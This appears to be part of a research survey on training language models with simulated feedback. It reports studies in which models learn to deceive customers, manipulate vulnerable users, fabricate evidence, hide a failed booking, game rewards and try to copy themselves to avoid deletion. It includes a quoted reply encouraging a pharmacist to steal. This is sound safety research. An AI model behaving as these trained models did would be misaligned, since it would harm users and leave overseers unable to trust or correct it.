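The paper's abstract pairs each gain with a harm, but two of its three pairs combine results from different models or methods. It pairs a 6.3% increase in sales with a 14.0% rise in deceptive marketing. The sales increase comes from Llama after filtered fine-tuning, which raised misrepresentation by 5.7%, while the 14.0% rise comes from Llama with text feedback. For elections, the abstract combines Llama's 4.9% gain with text feedback and Qwen's harms after filtered fine-tuning, although Qwen gained only 2.4 points that way. The social media figures all come from Qwen with text feedback. Pairing gains and harms from the same model and method changes the sizes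 of the effects more than their direction. For example, Llama with text feedback gained 4.9 points in elections, with 8.5% more populism and 26.2% more disinformation.

The "6.3% increase in sales" means that simulated customers chose the trained model's pitch 56.3% of the time when the only alternative was the untrained model's pitch, so this figure doesn't measure sales either.

El and Zou repeated the experiment with an audience of simulated people described by age, sex, education, income and type of neighbourhood instead of a biography. The average gain rose for sales and elections and fell slightly for filtered fine-tuning on social media. Harms rose less consistently, in 13 of the 20 comparisons. Populism and misrepresentation still rose for both models under both methods, but disinformation in elections was unchanged on average, and encouragement of unsafe acts fell slightly. A higher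 score therefore did not always come with more of every harm, and which harms rose depended on the simulated audience.

### Did the false messages win the votes?

The misrepresentation that GPT-4o detected cannot explain most of Llama's gain in sales. With text feedback, misrepresentation rose by 0.32 percentage points, while the win rate rose by 5.9 points. Even if every additional false pitch had turned a certain loss into a certain win, those pitches would have added only 0.32 points to the win rate. The rest must have come from something else, perhaps a livelier style or exaggeration too mild for GPT-4o to flag. In contrast, filtered fine-tuning increased Qwen's misrepresentation in sales but barely raised its win rate.

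For Qwen's social media posts, false figures could account for more of the gain, up to 3.1 of the 7.5 points. Yet selection alone may not explain how common those figures became. Picking the better of two messages can at most double the probability of any message. A model that perfectly fitted the chosen messages should therefore have reached a disinformation rate of no more than 3.3%, but Qwen reached 4.0% with filtered fine-tuning and 4.8% with text feedback. The excess could be due to chance, or fine-tuning may have taught a broader habit, such as adding precise figures. A control model fine-tuned on randomly chosen messages would help separate the effect of selection from that of fine-tuning, but El and Zou did not train one.

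To test persuasion with people, they asked participants to read pairs of pitches for 49 products and choose the one that would make them more likely to buy. Participants preferred the pitch from the text feedback version of the trained Llama in 520 of 925 choices (56.2%), very close to the 55.9% in simulation. The significance test treats every choice as independent, although all 925 came from 38 people, so the reported p-value understates the uncertainty.

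The result is good evidence that a model can learn from simulated customers to write pitches that appeal to real ones. It doesn't show that people rewarded the false claims, since the researchers did not compare true and false pitches or tell participants which were which. El and Zou suggest that real users might penalise fabrications because they can draw on outside knowledge. Such knowledge would help people spot a made-up death toll in a familiar story more than a made-up material for a watch case.

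### A chatbot trained to please its users

One round of selection between two candidates is mild. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) repeated the process until users' satisfaction stopped rising, and the harmful behaviour became much more extreme.

Their main method was an iterated version of KTO, a preference optimisation method. In each iteration, Llama-3-8B-Instruct talked to thousands of simulated users, and another language model rated every reply from 1 to 10 from the user's point of view. The researchers labelled the top sixteenth of conversations thumbs-up and the bottom sixteenth thumbs-down, trained on both groups, and used the new model in the next iteration. Each opening message produced only one conversation, so the selection compared conversations with different users instead of several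 possible conversations with the same user.

In early experiments, Williams and colleagues fine-tuned only on the best conversations, a procedure they liken to ReST-EM. They report similar results, although the model learned more slowly and less reliably than with KTO. The risk therefore extends to filtered fine-tuning, but the results below come from KTO.

| Setting | What the simulated user wanted | What earned high ratings | What the model learned |
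|---|---|---|---|
| Therapy talk | Support for a harmful habit, such as gambling or theft | Encouragement | To encourage the habit and sometimes advise on it |
| Booking assistance | A ticket or reservation, through a tool that always failed | Not admitting the failure | To claim success, carry on as if nothing had happened or discourage the booking |
| Action advice | Advice on trying something risky for the first time | A good experience after taking the risk | To leave out the dangers |
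| Political questions | An opinion on a disputed subject | Agreement | To agree strongly, however extreme the user's view |

Before training, the safety-trained model behaved well almost everywhere except in some action-advice conversations. Harmful behaviour appeared within a few iterations of training and then grew worse. In one therapy conversation, a pharmacist with a lottery habit was thinking of selling medicine from work to pay for tickets. After training, the model called the plan clever, suggested how to keep the inventory looking right and added, "You're not stealing, you're just borrowing against your future winnings."

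The same pattern appeared in Google's Gemma 2 models, including the largest, which has 27 billion parameters. All of these models are small and old by current standards.

### How the model learned to single out 2% of users

At first, every simulated user in the therapy setting rewarded harmful encouragement, which Williams and colleagues acknowledge is unrealistic. They then made most users give sensible feedback, while a minority, whom they call gameable, still rated harmful support highly. The model could see notes about each user, as if from a chatbot's memory. These described the gameable users as gullible or too dependent on the chatbot, and the others as independent.

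When only 2% of users were gameable, the model still learned to encourage harmful behaviour in those users while giving the rest appropriate advice. Williams and colleagues saw little sign that the effect weakened as the share of gameable users fell.

A short calculation shows why the average user gives so little protection. Let *g* be the probability that a user is gameable, given everything the model has read about them. Suppose a harmful reply gains *G* rating points with a gameable user and loses *L* points with anyone else. It has the higher expected rating when:

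g × G > (1 − g) × L, or g > L / (G + L)

With invented values of *G* = *L* = 4, the harmful reply scores higher on average when *g* is above 50%. If the model knew nothing about individual users, *g* would be 2% for everyone, and honest advice would score much higher on average. But a clue that is 49 times as common among gameable users raises *g* to 50%, and any stronger clue gives the harmful reply the higher average score. A note that calls the user gullible and appears only for gameable users is strong enough. Once the model can tell the groups apart, the highest-scoring reply to each doesn't depend on the groups' sizes, although a smaller group supplies fewer training examples.

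The model could also learn to identify gameable users from a clue unrelated to gullibility. In further experiments, half of the users were gameable, and in one version the two groups differed only in their favourite colour. The model learned to treat people who liked red as gameable and people who liked blue as not, and it learned this faster than it had learned to use the notes about gullibility. Williams and colleagues suggest that the word "gullible" may have made the safety-trained model more careful at first.

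Without any notes, the model could still use what people wrote to help distinguish gameable users from others. When both groups also began with identical messages, it had to rely on their later replies and made many mistakes. It behaved harmfully in 75% of conversations with gameable users and 20% of those with the others.

The most harmful models often scored about the same as the original model on published benchmarks for toxicity and sycophancy (the tendency to agree with or flatter the user). When 2% of users were gameable, the scores did not differ. Benchmarks are unlikely to include the cues that trigger the harmful behaviour, so a developer would have to look for it in conversations like those used in training.

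The researchers also asked a model trained with 10% gameable users to write private reasoning before it replied, which it had not done during training. In this reasoning, the model nearly always defended its harmful advice as good for the user, and sometimes defended deceiving them in the same way. It rarely stated an openly harmful motive. Williams and colleagues call this motivated reasoning, by analogy with people who build arguments for what they already want to do. They caution that written reasoning may not reflect how a model arrives at a reply, so it cannot show that the model intended to manipulate.

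### Why safety data and a filter only partly worked

Williams and colleagues first tried mixing ordinary safety examples, drawn from two public collections of preferred and rejected answers, into each round of training. This did little to reduce the harmful behaviour, even when safety examples made up 75% of the data. It did improve benchmark scores, so in the therapy setting the model looked safer even though its behaviour with gameable users hardly changed.

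Safety examples reward good behaviour on the prompts they cover, but simulated users still reward bad behaviour in their own conversations. If the model can tell the two situations apart, it can learn to behave differently in each.

Next, they used GPT-4o-mini to filter out harmful conversations before training. They tried a general instruction, a longer set of principles, and a harm rating from 1 to 5 with a cut-off of 2. A fourth version used the filtered conversations as negative examples instead of discarding them. Filtering often helped, but it failed in two ways, and no version was clearly best across the four settings.

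In therapy talk and political questions, the judge vetoed most of the harmful conversations, so the model trained only on borderline cases that passed. It still learned to produce harmful replies. A likely explanation is that slightly too indulgent replies scored better than frank ones, and the model generalised from these to more extreme replies. Discarding the extreme replies leaves nothing in the training data to push the model away from them.

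In booking assistance and action advice, the judge missed much of the harm. Filtering stopped the booking assistant from falsely claiming success, but the assistant learned to discourage the booking instead, for example by asking whether the user really wanted to visit New York in such weather. This is harder to detect, because a customer would eventually discover a false confirmation but might never realise that the question about the weather was there to hide a broken tool.

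### Was the feedback built to be exploited?

The researchers designed the simulated users to reward harmful replies, so the results may not apply to ordinary users. For example, the booking tool always failed. In action advice, simulated users who took the risk then had a good experience, which made them rate more generously.

Williams and colleagues concede that parts of this are unrealistic, but say they aimed to show that manipulation can emerge in plausible conditions, not to estimate how often it would. Their main defence is the 2% result. If a small minority of users is enough for manipulation to emerge, the simulated feedback only has to resemble the ratings of some real users. People may give such ratings because they prefer validation, rate a conversation before the harm appears or don't see what the software did. A few may deliberately reward bad behaviour.

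This answers the objection about numbers better than the one about consistency. The simulated minority reliably rewarded harm, and their notes or messages contained some clue that identified them. Real vulnerable people may rate chatbots rarely and inconsistently, and may be hard to distinguish from other users. However, a popular service collects far more conversations than these experiments did, which makes weak patterns easier to learn.

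The deception in the booking case does not depend on users being especially vulnerable, since nobody can mark down an error they cannot see. Taylor, Chua and colleagues, in *School of Reward Hacks*, also recall a precedent from a commercial model: OpenAI had to withdraw a version of ChatGPT that it had optimised too far towards pleasing users.

Williams and colleagues did not train on feedback from real people, which would have been expensive and ethically difficult in settings such as drug use. They point instead to work from the same year by Jiaxin Wen and colleagues, in which training on human ratings taught models to mislead the raters about answers to factual and programming questions.

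### A juror who only had to be convinced

A persuasion experiment answers part of the objection, because its simulated listener did not have to prefer harmful replies. In *Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization*, Wei, Desai and colleagues (2026) used GRPO, a reinforcement learning method, to train Qwen3 models as prosecutors in historical trials from London's Old Bailey court. A larger Qwen model played a juror and reported its probability of convicting after each of three exchanges. The prosecutor's reward was the rise in that probability, plus a small bonus for correct formatting.

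Each trial came with a fixed list of evidence, which makes fabricated claims easier to detect than in open debate. Before training, with a juror who started at a 10% probability of guilt, the 4-billion-parameter prosecutor raised that probability to 59% on average and the 8-billion-parameter one to 47%. After 100 training steps, both reached 96%. Over those steps, fabricated claims rose from about one per trial to more than six. Fabrication also became more common when the trained models played a house seller or a nutritionist, roles they had not trained for.

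Misrepresentation, pressure on the juror's beliefs and false information were among the tactics most strongly associated with conviction across 8,800 trials, after allowing for differences between cases and instructions. Logical argument was also associated with conviction, but the reward did not distinguish it from the other tactics, so training gave the prosecutor no incentive to prefer honest argument. The prosecutor fabricated evidence in 73% of trials after training against a neutral juror, and in nearly all trials after training against a sceptical one.

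Deception normally implies that the speaker knows the claim is false, so Wei and colleagues asked the models whether their own fabricated claims were true according to the evidence. Later versions of the prosecutor invented claims that were easier to recognise as false, but these versions were worse at recognising them. They made even more mistakes when asked mid-trial. Some of the fabrication therefore looks more like confusion than lying, though it still misleads the juror.

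The models learned to recognise fabrications almost perfectly, but their tactics barely changed. Fine-tuning them first on conversations free of bad tactics helped, but the effect faded once training rewarded only convictions. Penalising each bad tactic worked better, but it also made the prosecutors less persuasive.

The same language model played the juror and counted the fabrications, so any blind spots in the model affect both measures. Even so, a sixfold rise is much larger than the changes in *Moloch's Bargain*, and the set-up did not require a gullible user. *Used Car Salesbots?* (2026) reports a related pattern in bargaining, where agents trained by reinforcement learning made more deceptive offers as they pursued their own gain, though their language stayed bland.

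### From gaming one score to misbehaving elsewhere

The prosecutors' habits carried over to other kinds of persuasion. Taylor and colleagues asked whether learning to game harmless scores could lead to misbehaviour unrelated to the original task.

The researchers built 1,073 short dialogues covering 35 kinds of task. In each one, the user asked for something such as a poem or a simple function and explained how they would evaluate it. GPT-4o wrote the assistant's answers, which were poor work but scored well by that measure, for example by repeating favoured phrases or satisfying a few known tests. A judge model removed any answers that were dishonest or dangerous. The researchers then used supervised fine-tuning to train GPT-4.1 and three other models to imitate these examples, without selecting from the models' own outputs.

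The trained models also gamed new scores. They preferred graders who knew less about the subject, and when asked to write their own reward function, they wrote one that gave the maximum score. In a chess game played through a computer terminal, the trained model tried to cheat 94% of the time. When explicitly told to cheat, it succeeded in 8% of games, compared with 27% before training.

GPT-4.1 also gave some answers unrelated to scores. It wrote fantasies about dictatorship, encouraged a user to poison her husband and tried to copy its own parameters when told that it faced deletion. Taylor and colleagues call this emergent misalignment, broad misbehaviour that arises from training on a narrow fault. These answers were generally rarer than in models trained on insecure code or harmful medical advice, but attempts to avoid deletion were a particular concern.

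The variety of the examples mattered. Training GPT-4.1 only on the coding tasks did not produce the wider misbehaviour, while mixing many ordinary dialogues with the varied examples did not prevent it. This suggests that false acceptances may do a second kind of harm in outcome-filtered self-training, since the training set could collect many kinds of score-gaming even if no example looked dangerous. But the tasks were simple and the dialogues stated the scoring rule. Score-gaming in a filtered set would normally be rarer and less obvious.

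Results from reinforcement learning are mixed. Anthropic researchers reported in 2025 that models that learned to cheat on the company's programming tasks went on to misbehave in unrelated tests. Golechha, Black and Bloom tried to reproduce this in *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*, using open models of 7 to 120 billion parameters. They deliberately included three ways to pass programming tests without solving the problem, and told the models about them through instructions or documents used in earlier training.

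Most of the models learned to cheat, even when instructed not to. Wider misbehaviour was much less consistent. One 7-billion-parameter model gave misaligned responses 65% of the time in a test about framing a colleague, but only 2.5% of the time on a standard set of open questions. In one set-up, the largest model became less misaligned overall. Two models had already become worse after they were given the documents about cheating, before any reinforcement learning, so cheating during training was not the only cause. A model that learns to game one score can start to misbehave in other ways, but we can't reliably predict when from these results.

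### When selection makes an existing fault better or worse

Selection during self-training can strengthen or weaken a fault the model already has. According to *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment* (Africa and Mani, 2026), best-of-N selection reduces the share of faulty outputs if they become less common as scores rise, but increases it if they become more common, and increases it further with more candidates.

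For example, suppose a third of replies get low scores, a third medium and a third high, and that flattery appears in 20%, 30% and 40% of the replies in these groups, respectively. Best-of-4 selection picks a high-scoring reply 80% of the time, which raises the share of replies with flattery from 30% to 38%. If the three figures were 40%, 30% and 20% instead, selection would lower the share to 22%. Either change can happen even if the scorer doesn't measure flattery.

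Africa and Mani gave open models with 7 to 70 billion parameters one of four faults. The models then answered new prompts, and the researchers selected or revised the answers in several ways before fine-tuning the models on the results. Most of these methods relied on the models' own confidence or judgement. Across those methods, score-gaming fell in 63% of runs and emergent misalignment in 72%. Sycophancy fell in only 25% and usually rose. Reliance on misleading clues in the text was as likely to rise as to fall.

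The sycophancy test used arithmetic. For example, a user might suggest that the greatest common divisor of 48 and 18 is 8, when it is 6, and a sycophantic model would agree.

The experiment closest to outcome-filtered self-training used a separate reward model to choose which answers to keep. It produced the same pattern, with less score-gaming and less emergent misalignment but more sycophancy.

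As a control, Africa and Mani also trained models on a single answer to each prompt, with no scoring or selection. Score-gaming fell by 7.1 percentage points and emergent misalignment by 0.8, so training on the models' own text was enough to reduce both. Sycophancy fell by only 0.7 points in the control, but rose by 4.2 when the models selected their most confident answers and by 7.8 when they revised their drafts. The researchers therefore attribute the rise in sycophancy to selection and revision, and most of the other changes to fine-tuning on self-generated text.

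Most of the faults were only weakly related to the scores. In one test of score-gaming, the share of faulty answers varied only between 47% and 56% across score bands. Sycophancy may respond differently because agreeing with the user is a single, stable behaviour, while the models gamed scores in many different ways.

The change in sycophancy also depended heavily on the model's earlier training. Among the Llama models compared, sycophancy rose by 19.8 points in versions without instruction training and fell by 0.2 points in versions with it. Commercial assistants usually have such training, so the average result probably exaggerates their risk of sycophancy. The researchers had also implanted the faults, and implanted faults may be easier to strengthen or remove than those that arise naturally.

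Reducing the fault under study did not necessarily make a model safer. After this training, the models' average score on StrongREJECT, which measures compliance with harmful requests, rose from 0.003 to 0.113, with increases in 489 of 494 runs.

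## Does simulating further into the future close the gap?

A customer may rate an assistant highly for confirming a restaurant booking, then arrive to find there is no table. In *RLHS*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) propose Reinforcement Learning from Hindsight Simulation, which simulates what happens after the conversation, shows the result to the rater before they give a rating, and trains the model on that rating. In a simulated shop, this prevented the harm to customers that training on immediate ratings had caused. But products in a shop are easy to check, and a later result can still be misleading if the assistant can influence it or if people don't notice the harm.

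### Foresight value and hindsight value

A rating at the end of a conversation is partly a forecast. The customer hasn't used the product yet, so the rating depends on what they expect, and the assistant has just influenced those expectations. Liang and colleagues capture this with two definitions. Let *s* be a possible state of the world and *z* the customer's state of mind after the conversation. U(s, z) is the benefit the customer can expect if the world is in state *s* and they act on *z*. In slightly simplified notation:

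foresight value = Σ b(s | z) × U(s, z)

hindsight value = Σ w(s) × U(s, z)

Here b(s | z) is the probability the customer assigns to *s* after the conversation, and w(s) is the probability the simulator assigns to it. By making the customer more optimistic about the same product, the assistant can raise the foresight value but not the hindsight value, as long as w(s) doesn't depend on what the assistant claimed. Leaving the conversation out of the simulator's prompt is one way to ensure this. The customer's choice still depends on the conversation through *z*, which is necessary for good advice to earn credit.

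Suppose a customer needs a television with 8K resolution and none of the three on offer has it. Liang and colleagues score buying a product without the required feature as −1 and buying nothing as 0. A suitable purchase scores the lowest price of any suitable option divided by the price paid, so the best possible score is 1. Assume that if the assistant says option A has 8K, the customer is 90% sure that it does (an invented figure) and values a suitable television at 1.

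| Assistant's reply | Customer's choice | Foresight value | Hindsight value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Option A has 8K | Buys A | 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × (−1) = 0.8 | −1 |
| None of them has 8K | Buys nothing | 0 | 0 |

Training on the foresight value favours the lie by 0.8 points, and training on the hindsight value favours the truth by 1 point. In the actual experiment, a model trained on immediate ratings told such a customer that two of the three televisions had 8K, while the version trained with hindsight said that none did.

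The simulator can make some mistakes without changing this result. If it gives a probability *e* to option A having 8K, the lie has a hindsight value of 2e − 1, which is negative when *e* is below 50%. Above 50%, the lie scores better than the truth again. Liang and colleagues correctly argue that the assistant has no incentive to distort the predictions of a simulator that never reads its claims, but training can still favour steering customers towards products that the simulator already overrates.

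### Results in the shop

The researchers tested the method on advice about shopping, restaurants and online courses. In each scenario, a customer chose among three options, each with a price and eight features that were present, absent or unspecified. The assistant was given a table of all this information, while the customer had to ask about the features. Llama-3.1-70B played the customer, simulated the outcome and compared the service of two shops. In one version, it compared them straight after the conversations. In another, called partial hindsight, it was first told whether the product it had chosen met the customer's requirement.

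Liang and colleagues collected 10,000 training comparisons for each setting and trained small Llama models with DPO or PPO. They did not test filtered fine-tuning, which could use the same ratings to decide which conversations to keep. The table shows the shopping results for Llama-2-7B after PPO, with satisfaction rescaled from −1 to 1.

| Ratings used in training | Satisfaction | True utility |
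|---|---|---|
| Immediate | 0.97 | −0.71 |
| Hindsight, simulated by Llama-3.1-70B | 0.41 | 0.18 |
| Hindsight, simulated by the assistant's own model | 0.49 | 0.12 |

A satisfaction score of 0.97 corresponds to 4.94 out of 5. Only a bad purchase scores below zero, so an average utility of −0.71 means that at least 71% of these highly satisfied customers bought something without the feature they needed. With DPO, true utility was −0.51 after training on immediate ratings and 0.18 after training with hindsight. This is a large improvement, but 0.18 is only slightly better than the 0 that customers would get by buying nothing.

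Restaurant and course advice followed the same pattern. Training in the shop also affected accuracy on a set of unrelated hallucination tests. Llama-3-8B averaged 44% before training, 43% after training on immediate ratings and 50% after training with hindsight.

The researchers then recruited 200 people to shop with one of two DPO-trained versions of Llama-3-8B. Participants received a requirement, asked about the products and decided whether to buy. They rated the assistant, and buyers then learned whether the product met the requirement. Everyone rated the assistant again, and buyers chose whether to keep or return the product. The researchers used these returns to calculate the regret rate.

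| Measure | Trained on immediate ratings | Trained with hindsight |
|---|---|---|
| First rating (1 to 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Second rating (1 to 5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| True utility | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

The first ratings were almost identical, so a developer who collected only those would have missed the difference between the assistants. The later measures strongly favour hindsight training, but the study covered only ten scenarios with pre-written replies, so it sampled few of each model's answers. Participants were also assigned a requirement and did not have to live with the product. Since the study left out the untrained model, it can't show how much of the difference came from hindsight training helping and how much from training on immediate ratings doing harm.

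### How hard was this future to predict?

Most of the benefit remained when the assistant's own small model simulated the outcomes. This fits the theory, which allows for an inaccurate simulator as long as its errors don't depend on the assistant's claims. But true utility came from a known table of product features, so the result of a purchase was settled before the customer chose. Checking it probably took little more than reading one line, whereas no such table can show whether a course will lead to a job.

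On harder questions, the assistant and the simulator may share a mistake. A model that treats an unsafe medicine as safe will recommend it as the assistant and predict a good result as the simulator. In the television example, *e* would be above 50% for exactly the claims that the assistant gets wrong. Hiding the conversation from the simulator doesn't help, because the same model produces both the recommendation and the prediction, and using a different simulator helps only if it doesn't make the same mistakes.

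The simulated customers were realistic in this narrow task. In a separate study, 30 people judged each of ten scenarios, and in all ten the majority preferred the same shop as the simulated customer. With only ten scenarios, the true rate of agreement could still be about 70%.

Even a correct simulation can leave out something the customer needs to know. In one failure that Liang and colleagues report, a customer wanted a dishwasher with adjustable racks. Options A and B both had them, but A cost $950 and B cost $770. The model trained with partial hindsight said that only option A was suitable, so the customer bought it. The customer would then learn that the racks were adjustable and have no reason to complain, despite paying $180 too much. True utility for this purchase is 770/950, or 0.81, but partial hindsight doesn't reveal the 0.19 shortfall.

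The researchers also tested "oracle hindsight", which reveals the full information, and satisfaction and utility then rose together. Real customers rarely learn this much about the options they turned down.

### Results that the assistant can influence

Tutoring seems well suited to scoring by later results, because a tutor's success shows up after the lesson. *Training LLM-based Tutors to Improve Student Learning Outcomes in Dialogues* (2025) scores a tutor's candidate messages partly by whether a simulated student's next reply is correct, then trains with DPO. Dinucu-Jianu, Macina and colleagues (2025) looked further ahead in *From Problem-Solving to Teaching Problem-Solving*. They trained Qwen2.5-7B with GRPO and rewarded it when a simulated student could solve the problem after a conversation of up to 16 turns.

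When teaching quality was not part of the reward, the student's success rate rose by 36.2 percentage points over a lesson with the trained tutor, compared with 11.3 points with the untrained one. But the trained tutor gave away the solution in 89.5% of conversations, up from 29.3%. The student answered the same problem with the conversation still in view, so it could copy the answer. The test did not meet the key condition for hindsight, because the measured result depended directly on what the tutor had said.

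Dinucu-Jianu and colleagues added a penalty for lessons that judge models rejected. At one setting, the student's success rose by 25.3 points and leaks fell to 10.6%. Testing the student on a new problem would address the cause more directly, since copying the old answer would no longer help.

Other recent work on tutoring changes the simulated student. *StudentSim* (2026) used reinforcement learning to train a chess tutor, rewarding it for the quality of the student's revised move after hearing its advice. Competitive players rated the tutor's guidance higher when the reward came from a simulator trained to imitate students than when GPT-5.4 played the student, but the comparison did not test whether anyone became better at chess.

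*MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025) makes a more general case against rewarding simulated results. It mentions the hindsight method by name and argues that, for future systems far more capable than people, rewarding each step according to whether an overseer expects it to be useful would be safer. Its method optimises one step at a time and keeps observed consequences out of the reward.

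In one of their reinforcement learning experiments, a model summarised a loan application without mentioning the applicant's nationality, then accepted or rejected it using only the summary. The researchers built the data so that nationality always predicted the rewarded decision, while the applicant's cash flow predicted it only 70% of the time. A model trained in the ordinary way learned to hide nationality in the tone of the summary, but a model trained with MONA did not. The ordinarily trained model described the same finances more negatively for an English applicant than for a Welsh one.

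The hidden signal returned when Farquhar and colleagues used a rollout to score each summary. A frozen copy of the model made the decision from the summary, and the score was the quality of that decision. The trained model learned to influence the frozen copy through tone, so freezing the model that continues a rollout doesn't stop this kind of gaming.

In a simpler grid game, the researchers varied how far ahead the agent optimised. The agent was meant to push one box into a hole, after which a camera would end the game. Agents that optimised further ahead were more likely to block the camera with one box so that they could score with both.

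These results are consistent with the shop experiment. The lie about the television worked by inflating a forecast, and revealing the product's features corrected that forecast. In the loan experiment, the measured result rewarded unfair treatment, so seeing it more clearly would not help. MONA has the opposite weakness, because a model can still try to convince an overseer that a step will turn out well. Farquhar and colleagues say MONA cannot prevent flattery in single replies, and they don't recommend it for current systems. The choice between the methods depends on whether the assistant can more easily distort a person's forecast or influence the measured result.

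### How far ahead is far enough?

Liang and colleagues also give a formula for the cost of stopping a simulation early. They count a benefit at step *t* with weight γᵗ, where γ is between 0 and 1, so later benefits count for less. If the simulation stops after *N* steps, the error in comparing two assistants is at most:

γ^(N+1) × (highest reward − lowest reward) / (1 − γ)

Stopping after N steps could miss up to a fraction γ^(N+1) of the largest possible difference between the assistants. With γ = 0.9, stopping after 20 steps could miss up to 11% of that difference. With γ = 0.99, which gives more weight to the distant future, it could miss up to 81%, and reducing that to 11% would take about 220 steps. Detecting harm that builds up over months therefore takes a much longer simulation than detecting a bad purchase.

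The formula assumes that the simulated steps are accurate. If each step has a 95% chance of being right and one mistake spoils the rest, 20 steps will all be right only 36% of the time. A longer simulation leaves out less harm but adds more errors. Simulating more turns of conversation may not help either, if the simulated person learns only what the assistant tells them. In CollabLLM, longer windows changed the quality of the documents very little.

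Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Reactive Safety*, simulated the consequences of an assistant's advice years ahead. A language model predicted events that might follow from the advice, then events that might follow from those, and labelled each with a likelihood, severity and timescale. It also described how the events would affect different groups of people. The assistant revised its advice in light of these predictions, and the researchers trained it with DPO to prefer the revised versions.

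Revising answers this way made them safer according to GPT-4o, even before the DPO training. On three safety benchmarks, GPT-4o preferred the revised answers to best-of-N answers in 52% to 95% of comparisons. When GPT-4o-mini served as both assistant and simulator, the range was 52% to 99%.

These comparisons show that considering consequences can improve an answer, but they don't test whether the predicted events would happen. Sun and colleagues classified 72% of the errors in the simulated chains as errors of cause and effect. They also report that the method correctly predicted the fallout from Volkswagen's cheating on emissions tests, with the names and dates removed from the prompt. However, the simulator's training data probably covered the scandal, and removing the names would not remove that knowledge from the model.

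### When people are content with a bad result

A later rating exposes harm only if the person notices the harm and minds it. In the action-advice experiment by Williams and colleagues, simulated users enjoyed taking the risk, so they rated harmful advice highly even after the event.

Real ratings show a similar problem. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) used a model to classify more than 500,000 conversations that users of Anthropic's Claude had rated thumbs up or thumbs down. Conversations in which the user seemed to have adopted a false belief because of Claude received thumbs up more often than average. Those in which users had acted against their own values, for example by sending a message that Claude had drafted, received thumbs up much less often. These users often expressed regret, saying things such as "it wasn't me".

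The low ratings partly result from how the cases were identified, because regret was often the evidence that someone had acted against their values. The data also don't include how the same users would have rated a different answer. But the high ratings for false beliefs point to a case where waiting may not help, because a person who still believes a false claim has no reason to lower the rating.

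Some harm also takes longer to appear than a single conversation lasts. *Position* (2026), which argues for optimising language models for well-being, warns that single-session tests miss regret, loss of confidence and gradual over-reliance. Measuring such effects means following real people over time. Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues did so in *People readily follow personal advice from AI* (2025), a randomised trial with 2,302 people in the UK. Of those who discussed a personal matter with GPT-4o for 20 minutes, 75% followed its advice, but their well-being showed no lasting improvement. A simulator that counted following the advice as success would have scored most of those conversations too highly.

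## Which safeguards reduce gaming of the score?

Simulating outcomes further ahead still leaves some harm undetected, so developers also need to limit the damage from a wrong score. They can select less strongly, improve the scorer, act on outputs that a monitor flags as cheating, or compare scores with true outcomes. Penalising flagged outputs works very well when the monitor is perfect, but models often learn to evade imperfect monitors. Every method that reliably finds the point where training turns harmful requires data on some true outcomes.

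### Selecting less

Using fewer candidates, running fewer rounds and penalising movement away from the starting model all limit how far training can exploit the scorer's mistakes. They also limit real improvement, because they restrict good changes as well as bad ones. It is hard to tell from the score alone when to stop training early. When Shafayat and colleagues rewarded agreement with the majority, the reward jumped just as accuracy collapsed, so they could only have identified the stopping point by checking against the true answers.

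A KL penalty, which discourages a model from moving far from its starting point, may not prevent gaming. In *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL*, Wong, Engels and Nanda (2026) included this penalty in all their reinforcement learning runs, and Qwen3-4B still learned to cheat on programming problems. A cheat can be a few extra lines of code, so learning it may not require much change from the starting model.

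HedgeTune estimates where further selection starts to hurt. Khalaf, Verdun and colleagues (2025), in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, designed it for best-of-N and similar methods that leave the model unchanged. It needs a sample of outputs with both a proxy score and a true score. The algorithm ranks them by proxy score, gives each a position *u* from 0 (lowest) to 1 (highest), and records the true reward r(u) at each position. Best-of-N multiplies the probability of an output at position *u* by N × u^(N−1), so the average true reward stops rising when:

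∫ r(u) × (1 + N × ln u) × u^(N−1) du = 0

The integral runs from 0 to 1. The term in brackets is positive when *u* is above e^(−1/N) and negative when it is below, so drawing slightly more candidates moves probability from outputs below this threshold to outputs above it. With N = 10, the threshold is at about the 90th percentile. Going beyond 10 candidates therefore helps only if the top tenth of outputs are better, on a weighted average, than the ones they replace.

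Suppose the true reward equals *u*, the output's score percentile written as a fraction, for 95% of outputs, but is zero for the 5% with the highest scores, which the scorer badly overrates. If the highest-scoring candidate is selected, the average true reward is 0.45 with one candidate, 0.62 with four, 0.52 with 10 and 0.07 with 50. HedgeTune would choose four.

Khalaf and colleagues tested a similar case with 60,000 responses to one prompt. Tuned selection picks a candidate at random, with better odds for higher scores, and HedgeTune sets how much better those odds are. When the proxy was misleading only in the top 5%, tuned selection raised the true reward by about 10% over ordinary best-of-N, starting at around 50 candidates. When the proxy always ran counter to the true reward, the best setting was no selection.

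The main difficulty is obtaining true scores. In the more realistic test, Khalaf and colleagues used 800 prompts with 12,600 responses each, about 10 million responses, and took the "true" scores from a larger reward model. Nobody could collect that many human judgements. Khalaf and colleagues suggest calibrating with a strong judge model instead, but HedgeTune would then avoid only the mistakes that the judge detects. Labels are most useful at the top of the ranking. When N is 100, the region that matters is the top 1%, and a random sample of 1,000 outputs has only 10 there. It therefore makes sense to label extra high-scoring outputs and correct for the oversampling when calculating averages.

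Khalaf and colleagues argue that the true reward has at most one turning point as N grows, which would make it easy to find. This holds if the true reward rises with rank and then falls, but other patterns can produce several turning points. If the only good outputs lie between the 60th and 80th percentiles and in the top 0.1%, the chance of picking a good one is 20% with one candidate, 30% with three, 3% with 20 and 63% with 1,000. Plotting the true reward across the full range of N is therefore safer than accepting the first peak.

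Each round of fine-tuning changes the model's outputs and therefore the relation between rank and true reward, so the calibration that Khalaf and colleagues call "one-time" would have to be repeated every round. *B-STAR* (Zeng, Huang and colleagues, 2024) does something similar in filtered fine-tuning for mathematics. Before each round, it tries different sampling temperatures and score thresholds on a small set of problems, then chooses the combination that best balances the number of good solutions against their share of the accepted ones. This improved accuracy, but it relied on known answers and was designed to keep training productive rather than to stop gaming.

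### A scorer that misses less

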